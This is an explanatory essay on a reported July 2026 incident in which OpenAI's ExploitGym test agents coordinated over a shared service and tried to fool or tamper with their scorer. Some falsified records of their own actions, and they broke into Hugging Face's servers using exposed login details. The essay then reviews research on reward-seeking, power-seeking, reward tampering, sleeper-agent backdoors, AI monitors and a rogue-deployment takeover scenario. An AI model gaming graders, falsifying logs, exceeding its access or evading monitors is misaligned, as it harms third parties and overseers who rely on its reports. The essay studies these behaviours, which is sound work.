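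The researcher who had posted the test disagreed. This version of o3 had received no safety training, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from cheating, and its reasoning often concluded that nobody would catch it or that the developers wanted it to cheat. A model that sought reward as a means to some later goal might have reasoned the same way, and he thinks we can't tell whether o3 was such a model or sought reward for its own sake. Until researchers can tell, a developer who catches a model chasing its score can't safely assume that the score is its only goal.

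## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were language models that OpenAI had equipped with tools so that it could test their hacking skills. They broke in while trying to cheat on the test, though nobody had asked them to attack a real company.

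Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt had asked Turner in 2024 about training capable systems for a long time on varied tasks scored by outcomes. The investigators could read the agents' private reasoning, so their findings are useful evidence about what such agents pursue outside situations designed to test their motives.

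### How a test became an attack

The test was ExploitGym. In each task, the agent has to use a known flaw in a program to obtain a piece of secret text called a flag. The instructions forbid obtaining it any other way. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw can't be used to obtain the flag.

From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each of them to work alone. What followed, in outline, was this:

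1. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in a software service that the agents shared. It asked for help, others answered, and the service became a message board.
2. Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded from it that the scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating.
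3. Hundreds of agents began looking for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it. One agent handed out many of the assignments.
4. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details that were exposed on the internet. The next day agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and by the afternoon about 60% of the traffic on the board concerned the attack.
5. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

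About 1,200 agents used the board during this period and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual safeguards against hacking.

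### What the investigators could see

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with a copy of the message board. They spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse. Almost all the evidence came from the week of 7–13 July. The investigators also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, so they couldn't test whether changing the situation changed the model's behaviour.

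The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying but could not rule it out.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. They also admit that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

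The findings about scale are fairly reliable, because the investigators traced nearly all of a sample of 100 messages to agents whose transcripts they had. The findings about motives are less certain, because they depend on what the agents wrote and how another model interpreted it.

### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons.

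| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared computers or login details | 66 |
| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer or obtain its code, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. The motives also overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution and show how the scorer had judged it.

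In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Many were, but they could already produce the correct flag for any task. They lacked a way to make it look as if they had obtained it honestly.

The agents were trying to beat a transcript check that OpenAI's scorer did not perform, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out. Højmark and colleagues had shown in experiments that late versions of o3 changed their behaviour to suit what they believed about their grader. Hundreds of agents now did something similar outside an experiment.

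The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another joined but decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing a real person to ask for access to a dataset, a second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first obeyed.

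Few agents showed such restraint. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in it.

### Deceiving the scorer and deceiving people

At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% succeeded in falsifying a record, though the investigators found only small tests of this. The agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks.

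The agents rarely seemed interested in deceiving people. Two agents that gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions were among the clearest exceptions. In their reasoning, the agents wrote openly about fooling the scorer. Agents considered whether to alert a human in only three to six transcripts, and none of them alerted anyone.

A schemer would have cared about what people might discover later. One reader of the early reports objected that the agents might have wanted to avoid detection but been bad at it. This is less likely given the transcripts, in which the agents worked hard to deceive the scorer and hardly mentioned people. But the investigators warn that their search could have missed a few serious cases.

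### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the board's experiments required an agent to risk its own task. For example, some agents disabled the program they had to attack, to find out how OpenAI's system would respond. If the experiment failed, they had almost no chance of passing. Agents with plenty of time left recruited others near the end of their runs, and sometimes pressured them heavily.

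The volunteers often had little to lose by this apparent altruism, because many had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Suppose such an agent gives itself a 2% chance of passing, and thinks its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it would give up 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain 3 in total. It would therefore volunteer if it cared more than 1/150 as much about another agent's pass as about its own. So these sacrifices are evidence that the agents cared about more than their own scores, but not that they cared very much about each other.

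Other agents put their own tasks first. One agent prepared to run a type of risky experiment it had proposed, but decided against it shortly before submitting its answer because it thought the risk to its own task was too high.

The agents may also have cooperated because OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents. OpenAI thinks this training carried over to agents that were supposed to be working separately.

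### What OpenAI found in the training

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day the investigators published theirs. OpenAI describes the incident as reward hacking and says the agents aimed to find solutions online. It also mentions their attempts to trick the scorer, so the two accounts are compatible. But its emphasis on the search for solutions makes the attack sound more like copying from an answer key than it was.

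Its most useful evidence concerns training, which the investigators had agreed not to cover. OpenAI searched the reasoning from earlier training runs and found that cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got hold of the hidden original, copied it and received a reward, so training reinforced the cheating.

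During training, agents had also increasingly explored parts of their computer environment that they had no permission to use, and some earned rewards by doing so. They also left messages for each other in places OpenAI had not provided for this purpose. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds increased sharply. In May, agents in training had already used exposed Hugging Face login details while looking for a missing file.

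Agents were also more likely to discuss a task on the board if it was impossible. No model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These are only 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so a task from this group was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

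These findings fit Turner's description of what reward does. Training had separately strengthened cheating, exploring and improvised cooperation, and in July the agents combined them. The findings also support his warning about training for agency, because OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent and it kept going when its task was impossible.

OpenAI says that the tools and instructions it uses in its public products can make this kind of attack more than 100 times less likely. That result comes from its own preliminary experiments, which don't show whether the model's motives had changed or only its behaviour under those instructions.

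### Did the agents want reward?

Turner's test for a reward optimiser is whether the agent chooses the reward or the completed task when it can have only one. An agent with an impossible task doesn't have this choice, because it can only fail honestly or cheat. An agent that badly wanted to solve the task might look for a workaround, just as one that wanted a high score would.

Still, several facts suggest that the agents wanted the score. They spent days trying to make a faked solution convincing, though they knew it would not use the flaw they had been told to use. They had correct flags but looked for ways to disguise where these came from, because they expected the scorer to reject them. They also tried to deceive the process that assigned the score, which resembles one of the conditions in Turner's 2025 predictions.

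The incident doesn't meet his other conditions, because many of the agents had no such choice and all were doing the same kind of task. It also took place during a test, so the score would not have been used to train the agents. If they sought reward, they were pursuing something that looked like the scores from their training.

To find out whether the agents preferred the score or the task, OpenAI would need to give the same model tasks it can solve, along with an easier way to get a high score. The 93% figure is weak evidence that the model would often do the task, because agents with solvable tasks seldom appeared on the board. But some of those agents may have finished before they found the board. The evidence therefore supports the claim that these agents pursued the score when honest work failed better than the claim that they preferred the score to the task.

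### A narrow goal with broad means

For most of the agents, the final aim seems to have been passing a single test, and attacking another company was a way to get information about it. The agent that had organised much of the earlier work lost interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no connection between the company and the programs they had to attack. Some of the other agents lost their access and just waited for it to return.

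But the agents' plans went well beyond their own tasks. Two-thirds of the agents in the table above wanted shared computers or login details, often with only a vague idea of how these would help. Some wanted to make the whole group more capable. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with more time left, so the project could continue after its own run ended.

The agents' narrow goal therefore did not keep their behaviour narrow. One commenter pointed out that an agent can have a short-sighted goal and still make far-reaching plans to achieve it. A blocked task, a lot of time and many willing helpers were enough to lead agents working on a test question to attack a company.

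We can't tell whether any agents also had a lasting goal of their own. A good test would be to let an agent pass its task and then see whether it kept seeking access or helping the group. Nobody has reported running this test on the main model.

### Cotra's assessment

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave her personal view after the findings came out. She had expected to find a few agents stealing answers, and the scale, the cooperation and the tampering with records all surprised her. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

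She expects AI agents to be capable of setting up a "rogue deployment" within about six months, meaning that they could keep running secretly inside an AI company without its control. From there, she thinks events could go like this:

1. The hidden agents weaken the systems that are supposed to detect them.
2. They bring newer and more capable models into the group.
3. The company hands more of its work to these models, until the group controls both the company and the development of future AI.
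4. Governments and armies come to depend on the same systems, which gives the group a chance to take power by force.

She also worries that there won't be another warning this clear, because future agents may concentrate on fooling human investigators.

Some readers took her to mean that a takeover could happen within six months, and one asked how that could possibly work. Another reader explained that her six-month estimate applied only to the rogue deployment. A third doubted that "rogue" was the right word for agents that were trying very hard to complete their task.

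"More than halfway" is a personal judgement, since nobody has a scale for this. The incident is stronger evidence for her view of what agents can do than for her view of what they might want. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of an OpenAI system. Access can therefore outlast the agents that gained it, even if none of them planned this. But her scenario also requires agents that work to stay hidden for months, and the July agents mostly cared about a test that would soon be over.

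### Does score-seeking threaten human control?

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident, when much less was known, a group of AI safety researchers had thought the agents' motive looked like score-seeking, in which an AI tries to get a high score from whatever is grading its current actions, regardless of instructions, side effects or later consequences. They thought such an AI, like fitness-seekers in general, was less dangerous than a schemer because it has little reason to sabotage future safety research or to avoid being caught afterwards. But they argued that it could still lead to humans losing control.

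Their first argument is that if companies rely on AI to make more powerful AI safe, a score-seeking model may produce work that only looks successful. People might not notice, or they might notice but have nobody else to do the work in time. This argument doesn't depend on the model seeking power, and it is the more convincing of their two main arguments because the July agents spent days making failure look like success.

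The second argument is that a capable enough score-seeker would eventually take power from humans, since this would be the most reliable way to get a high score. Suppose an agent cares only about passing its current task, and would pass with probability p by ordinary means or probability t by some drastic plan. It will choose the drastic plan whenever t is greater than p. On an easy task p is close to 1, so the agent will choose the plan only if it is almost certain to work. On an impossible task p is 0, so the agent will choose any plan that has some chance of working.

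Many of the July agents were in the second position. A developer could improve their position by giving an agent partial credit, say 0.6, for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. The drastic plan would then be attractive only if t were above 0.6. But agents would have a reason to call hard tasks impossible, so someone would have to check their claims.

The researchers also said that the attack might show a model inventing a strategy that training had never reinforced. One of them had doubted that AI would try to take over if doing so was very different from anything it had done in training, and the incident made him less confident in that view. OpenAI later found that agents had practised most of the separate steps in training, which weakens this point somewhat, though combining them into an attack on this scale still seems to have been new.

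They also warned against simply training models not to cheat in the ways developers notice. A score-seeker could learn which tricks get caught and keep using the others, so the remaining cheating would be the hardest to detect.

Much of the disagreement is about whether one AI can monitor another. A score-seeking monitor should report an attack if reporting earns it a higher score, whereas schemers might protect each other. The researchers said they didn't know what a copy of the July model would do as a monitor. Transcripts released later are discouraging, since the agents helped each other to their own detriment and none alerted a human. But none was working as a monitor or could expect a higher score for reporting.

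One commenter asked whether a few expensive, extremely thorough investigations would give a monitor enough reason to report the truth, or whether investigations would have to be cheap and frequent. Suppose a monitor earns 1 point for calling a transcript clean, but loses 200 points if an investigation finds an attack in it. If the chance of an investigation is 1%, hiding an attack earns about 1 point and loses 2 on average, so a score-seeking monitor should report it.

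One of the researchers replied that this might work if the monitor reasons about the score it can expect. But the monitor may instead have learned from earlier transcripts of similar attacks that people had missed and labelled clean. It would then repeat their mistake, and a few resource-intensive investigations might not provide enough corrected examples to change this. He was unsure, but leaned towards thinking that each investigation would have to use few enough resources for many to be carried out.

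The commenter answered that an AI attempting a takeover would have to generalise far beyond its training, so a monitor that generalised equally well might need only a few corrected examples. On that view, a developer could start with about 20 investigations at $10 million each, then investigate a small random sample of later cases.

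## The argument that training for agency produces broad and dangerous goals

Most of the agents in the July attack seem to have had only the goal of passing one test. In 2024, Greenblatt and Turner had discussed the more general danger that training for agency might produce much broader goals. Turner took this danger seriously but did not think it obvious that catastrophe would follow by default. Three arguments go further than he did. They assume different kinds of AI, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

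### Goals that extend beyond the task

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an AI built much like today's language models. Developers pretrain it, then tune it on a wide range of computer tasks with model-free RL and human feedback. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Planning is an efficient way to do varied and long tasks. Training will therefore increasingly produce networks that favour certain outcomes and choose actions by predicting which ones lead there.
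2. Some of these goals will be broad, reaching well beyond the assigned task.
3. Some broad goals will conflict with what people want, because training reinforces any goal that consistently goes along with reward.
4. Most broad goals give an AI reasons to gain resources, influence others and avoid shutdown.
5. An AI that understands its own training will behave well while it is being watched, because high scores protect its goal and earn people's trust.
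6. A capable enough AI of this kind could take power from humans.

None of these steps requires the AI to want reward, or its developers to build a planner, so the argument could be right even if Millidge was wrong about direct optimisation. But all six steps have to hold, so someone who gave each an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones held would give the conclusion about a 26% chance. That person could agree with Turner that catastrophe isn't the default and still refuse to train an AI this way.

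The claim that training produces planning has gained support since 2022. The Sokoban network learned to form plans through model-free training, and the July agents made and revised plans together for days.

The evidence that goals will be broad is less direct. InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions mostly in English but also followed them in French, so it seems to have learned something more general than its training required. Ngo and colleagues expect goals to generalise to longer periods in the same way, because "follow instructions" is simpler to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". They compare this with people, who evolved to seek the approval of those around them and now seek it from strangers across the world. But following instructions in another language is very different from pursuing a goal for years, and a broad goal of following instructions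 would be mostly good.

A trained goal might also be limited to one episode, meaning a single attempt at a task. Training scores only what happens in the episode, so an AI that spends effort on what comes afterwards should score slightly worse. Training should therefore weaken goals that extend beyond the episode, but this pressure disappears when such a goal doesn't lower the score. For example, an AI whose goal is to pass the current test may behave identically to one whose goal is to pass every future test, in which case training can't favour either goal.

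Ngo and colleagues reply that people live for decades but sometimes pursue goals over centuries by passing them to later generations, and that an AI could do this by starting new copies of itself. The July agent that passed its notes to a successor did something similar on a small scale. The developer also decides how long an episode lasts, so if a company trains an AI to run a business for a year, a goal confined to one episode already covers a year.

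### Would the goals be bad ones?

Broad goals are dangerous only if they conflict with what people want, and Ngo and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. If human raters make consistent mistakes, an AI may learn to be convincing instead of truthful. It may learn to pursue high scores for their own sake. Or it may learn to pursue something that was only a means to success in training, such as gaining resources, because many tasks require it.

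If a planner's learned reward is wrong, improving its world model may not help, because more accurate predictions let it pursue the wrong outcome more competently. Progress that makes Millidge's preferred systems more reliable in other ways could therefore also make them more dangerous.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that any of this leads to goals bad enough to cause a catastrophe. The known examples mostly involve simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. A language model can explain why that would be a mistake. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

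This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean, but weak evidence about what they will do. METR's tests of o3 showed that a model can cheat even when it knows that cheating goes against the user's intentions. Ngo and colleagues had predicted this, because training selects for a high score whether or not the model understands that its developers wanted something else.

Thorstad is right that no known case of a badly learned goal comes close to catastrophe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known reward hacking is harmless and that developers can typically correct the objective. But they argue that once an AI is capable enough, pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe. This argument depends heavily on the objective staying fixed. Developers change their objectives all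 the time, which protects them as long as they notice a problem before the AI can prevent the correction.

### Why training might favour far-sighted goals

Ngo and colleagues also explain how training could remove a narrow bad goal and leave a broad one. Suppose an AI values action A at 1 point and action B at 0, but its developers reward only B. The AI expects to make 1,000 choices in training and a million after release.

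- If it considers only the present choice, it picks A. Training then changes it until it picks B.
- If it plans far ahead, it picks B 1,000 times, which gives training no reason to change it. After its release it picks A a million times.

In this example, both versions of the AI start with the same preference, but only the far-sighted one keeps it. The example is a good reason not to rely on training to remove broad goals once they exist. It is a weaker reason to expect such goals to arise, because the AI must become far-sighted and understand its training before the developers' rewards change its preference.

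The experimental evidence has the same limitation. In 2024, Hubinger and another group of colleagues trained language models to behave well at first and badly after a certain date. Safety training often failed to remove the bad behaviour from the largest models, but the researchers had put it there deliberately, so the result does not show that it would arise on its own.

### Power and the power-seeking theorem

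The claim that broad goals lead to power-seeking depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch one coffee needs to survive for a few minutes, but a robot with a goal for the next century benefits from survival and resources for much longer.

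In 2021 Turner himself, with four colleagues, published the best-known mathematical version of this argument. In a simple example, an agent can either switch itself off for good or stay on and choose one of three activities to do for ever. Rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are assigned at random, one each, to being off and to the three activities. Being off gets the highest reward in six of the 24 possible assignments. In the other 18, a patient agent does better by staying on.

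Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward the agent can get from s by acting as well as possible. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. R(s) is the reward for the present state, which is subtracted because power concerns the future. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. In the example, being off has a power of 1.5, the average of the four rewards. Staying on has a power of 2.75, because the best of the three activities is worth 3 in three-quarters of cases and 2 in the rest.

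Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of shuffling rewards among states, states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer, and the best policy will usually keep those options open. They conjectured from this that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse. Power would help with most goals. Intelligent agents will tend to seek it. They will seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. He accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the claim about disempowerment, and he thinks the theorem fails to establish it for these reasons:

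- Avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering people. Keeping options open might even favour leaving people in control of their lives, since the agent would have more others to interact with.
- Developers could replace the "off" state with many harmless ones, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. With nine ways of counting sheep and three real activities, the highest reward falls on counting sheep 75% of the time, so most agents should go to sleep. If an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep are equivalent, then counting states tells us little about its choices.
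- Shuffling rewards doesn't tell us what a trained agent wants. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he did not come close to having the opposite preference just because someone can write it down.

In an earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad makes a similar criticism of a theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares.

The objection about shuffling is convincing, and it resembles Turner's own reply in 2024 to the counting argument for schemers. Counting possible reward functions or possible schemers doesn't show how likely real training is to produce each one. But Thorstad sets a high standard by asking for a claim about "a wide range of intelligent agents". In the version of the argument he quotes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith claims only that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans. If companies run a million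 highly capable agents and one in 100,000 seeks such power, there will be ten that do.

Better evidence for power-seeking now comes from training itself. OpenAI found that some of its agents had earned rewards through unauthorised exploration. These agents sought far less power than Thorstad's catastrophic claim requires, but the finding is direct evidence that training can reinforce power-seeking.

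### A planner that takes control of its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, make the argument closest to Millidge's forecast. Their agent plans far ahead and has to learn its goal from its rewards. They imagine a box whose screen shows how good the state of the world is, and a camera that reads the screen and sends the number to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by the number on the box or by the number the camera sees, and nothing it has observed in ordinary operation can rule out the second explanation.

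The argument uses six assumptions, in rough paraphrase:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the box explanation and against the camera explanation.
4. Testing the two explanations costs little, whichever is right.
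5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The agent could test the explanations by holding a card that reads "1" in front of the camera. Suppose its normal work earns 0.9 per step, and the card would earn 1 if the camera explanation is right. The test costs at most one step's reward, 0.9. If the agent gives the camera explanation only a 1% chance but plans for another 10,000 steps, it expects to gain

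0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10

so it should try the card. If it plans for only 100 steps, the expected gain is 0.1 and it should keep working. This is why myopia, meaning that an agent plans only a short way ahead, is one of the remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss.

Once the agent knows that the camera matters, the remaining risk to it is that somebody will remove the card. It can always make this a little less likely by gaining more control over its surroundings, and people can't stop it if they are the weaker side. Writing for The Decoder, the researchers concluded that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

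Turner objects to the assumption about hypotheses, arguing that a trained agent may not be thinking about reward at all. In reply, Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* imagines an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to work out what earns points in each game and then do it, which is what Cohen means by trying to get reward. The two-lever game described earlier is a smaller example of this. Turner also compares trained agents to people, who mostly don't try to maximise the brain's reward signals, but Cohen rejects the comparison because human goals come partly from instinct.

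His reply works for agents that receive rewards while they act and learn from those rewards. R1-Zero did not, so it could not have run the card experiment, though the July agents ran experiments of that general kind on OpenAI's system. An agent might also understand the camera explanation without acting on it, just as a monk may know that a drug would feel wonderful but refuse it because it would change what he cares about.

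A pretrained model might also have the bias that the argument assumes is absent. Its training data includes a great deal of text in which people want clean rooms and working programs, and hardly any in which they want a camera to see the number 1. The last two assumptions also depend on what the agent can do. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that the assumption about possible achievements fails when an AI has a restricted set of actions, as AlphaZero does, but that internet access could provide many more.

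Cohen gives a 40% chance that the assumption about rational learning fails for at least 40% of very advanced agents. He gives a 25% chance that the assumption about the missing bias fails for at least 35% of them, and a 30% chance that the assumption that tests involve little loss fails for at least 30%. He gives only a 10% chance that every dangerous agent violates at least one assumption. These numbers are deliberately optimistic, and he still arrives at a risk of at least 39%. Of the 61% chance of survival he allows for, 48 percentage points come from people preventing the deployment of such agents, so his estimate depends at least as much on politics as on how planners behave.

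### Imitation or search

Byrnes's argument starts from what an AI would have to achieve. He sets it out most fully in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people:

1. An AI that can build up companies for years or invent new sciences chooses actions that would be astronomically unlikely by chance, so something must explain how it finds them.
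2. Only two explanations work in practice. The AI imitates people, or it searches for actions that bring about outcomes it wants. Byrnes calls the second "consequentialism".
3. Imitation brings human kindness with it, while consequentialism makes an AI ruthless unless its developers know how to prevent this, and nobody does yet.
4. Only consequentialism can go far beyond what people already know, so only consequentialism can reach superintelligence.
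5. Such an AI would be enormously valuable, so developers will keep trying until they build it.

Byrnes expects this future AI to resemble the human brain, which he regards as a model-based RL system, and to have more in common with MuZero than with today's language models.

To explain why such an AI would be ruthless, he imagines someone with no social instincts watching a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns how to get ice cream, but has no wish to fit in and no concern for the man. An AI that searches for good outcomes also exploits whatever its objective leaves out. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

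RL experiments support a milder claim, that the danger depends on how hard the AI searches and how much its objective omits. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimising an imperfect reward did harm only past a certain point. Byrnes could reply that a superintelligence would search very hard.

### Do language models escape the argument?

Byrnes thinks that current language models owe about 99% of their competence to imitation, and that this is why most of them seem fairly nice. He illustrates this in *Foom & Doom 2* with made-up chances of producing a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ for an untrained network, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RL on checkable answers. Pretraining doubles the chance about 156 times and all later training about eight times, so pretraining accounts for 95% of the doublings.

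The measure may be a poor guide to safety, because the last eight doublings, which turn a model that fails 999 times in 1,000 into a useful one, may also determine which of its human-like habits survive. Byrnes accepts that his estimate could become outdated if RL on checkable answers grows enough, and says people should then worry more about deception. He cites the pass@k studies to support his view, but one commenter objected that RL's share of training has grown since those papers.

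Byrnes also expects different kinds of training to affect a model's character differently. RLHF removes much of the incoherent and bad-tempered behaviour that comes from internet text, but it rewards kindness that hides a scheme as much as real kindness. RL on checkable answers selects for success by any means, which he thinks makes scheming more common.

He concludes that either language models will always depend mainly on imitation, or someone will find a way to give them the full power of consequentialism. In the first case, he argues, they will never reach superintelligence and some other kind of AI will replace them. In the second, they will become ruthless by default. He expects the first but thinks both end badly.

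A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* proposed a third possibility, that RL on top of imitation might produce an AI that pursues outcomes but keeps human-like goals. The objection is plausible because pretraining seems to influence how a model interprets its rewards. In Anthropic's experiment with inoculation prompting, telling the model it was allowed to cheat prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, apparently because of what the model had learned about cheating from human text. But the experiment also shows that imitation can supply bad dispositions as well as good ones, since the model came to act like an untrustworthy person when it was not given permission.

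### The sealed box

Byrnes answered the commenter with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are left in a sealed box, with a virtual world inside, for the equivalent of thousands of years. The question is whether they would make the kind of scientific and technological progress that humanity has made since the Stone Age. The models are given no training data from the future, because our ancestors had none.

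He considers how they might do it:

1. The models could keep their discoveries as text and read them when needed. Byrnes thinks this would fail because language models struggle with large amounts of complicated, connected material that is very different from their training.
2. They could update their own parameters with new ideas. But something would then have to decide which ideas to keep.
3. If they kept whatever seemed right, their mistakes would build up over time. The choice therefore has to depend on whether ideas achieve results.
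4. Over the centuries, this selection by results would gradually replace what the models had learned from people, including their kindness.

The thought experiment is useful because it raises the question of where new knowledge comes from once there are no more people to copy. Its weak point is the inference that selecting ideas by results leads to the loss of human dispositions. Lean selects proofs by whether they are correct, which gives a mathematician no reason to become ruthless. Human scientists also select ideas by results, and they still have social instincts. The commenter asked why a model could not learn the whole process by imitation, including those instincts.

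Byrnes replied that language models are good at imitating a person before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not at imitating how the person changes during that month. The commenter suggested that people who could remember only the last hour might still invent almost anything if they took careful enough notes. No decisive test yet supports either claim. The commenter was also pessimistic, and thought that developers who put RL-trained language models in the box would probably make them ruthless by accident.

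### Are failures becoming less coherent?

All three arguments imagine an AI that pursues the wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether the mistakes of current models look like this. They gave each model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

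For example, suppose two models each fail 10% of the tests on a set of programming tasks. The first always fails the same tests, so its incoherence is 0. The second passes each test 90% of the time. For each test, its bias² is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its incoherence is 0.9.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, real programming problems and questions about AI safety. Their main results were these:

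| What the researchers varied | What happened to incoherence |
|---|---|
| Questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions | Rose in every setting |
| Longer and shorter attempts at the same question | Much higher in the longer attempts, with similar accuracy |
| Larger Qwen3 models, easy questions | Fell |
| Larger Qwen3 models, hardest questions | Stayed the same or rose, with noisy results |
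| A larger reasoning allowance | Fell slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging several answers | Fell, with variance divided by the number of answers |

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks seemed to learn the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

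This is good evidence against assuming that a model becomes a perfect optimiser as it improves. But the measure can miss occasional deliberate misbehaviour. If a model sabotages a program in one attempt in 100 and otherwise passes the test, its incoherence is 0.99, even if it planned the sabotage carefully.

Hägele and colleagues also think the objectives of their tasks had no serious flaws. Where the objective is flawed, they worry that a consistent error could dominate as models improve. The July attack was such a case because many of its tasks were impossible. The agents could correct each other's mistakes through the message board, which may have kept the attack going when single agents lost track. Averaging reduced variance in the study for a similar reason.

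### Agents inside AI companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR investigated more broadly whether agents inside AI companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment like the one in Cotra's scenario. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models with METR, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

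METR concluded that AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months. METR uses "motive" to mean that agents might attempt harmful actions, which an agent could do just to get more computing power for its current task. The finding about motive therefore does not establish that any agent had a long-term goal of its own.

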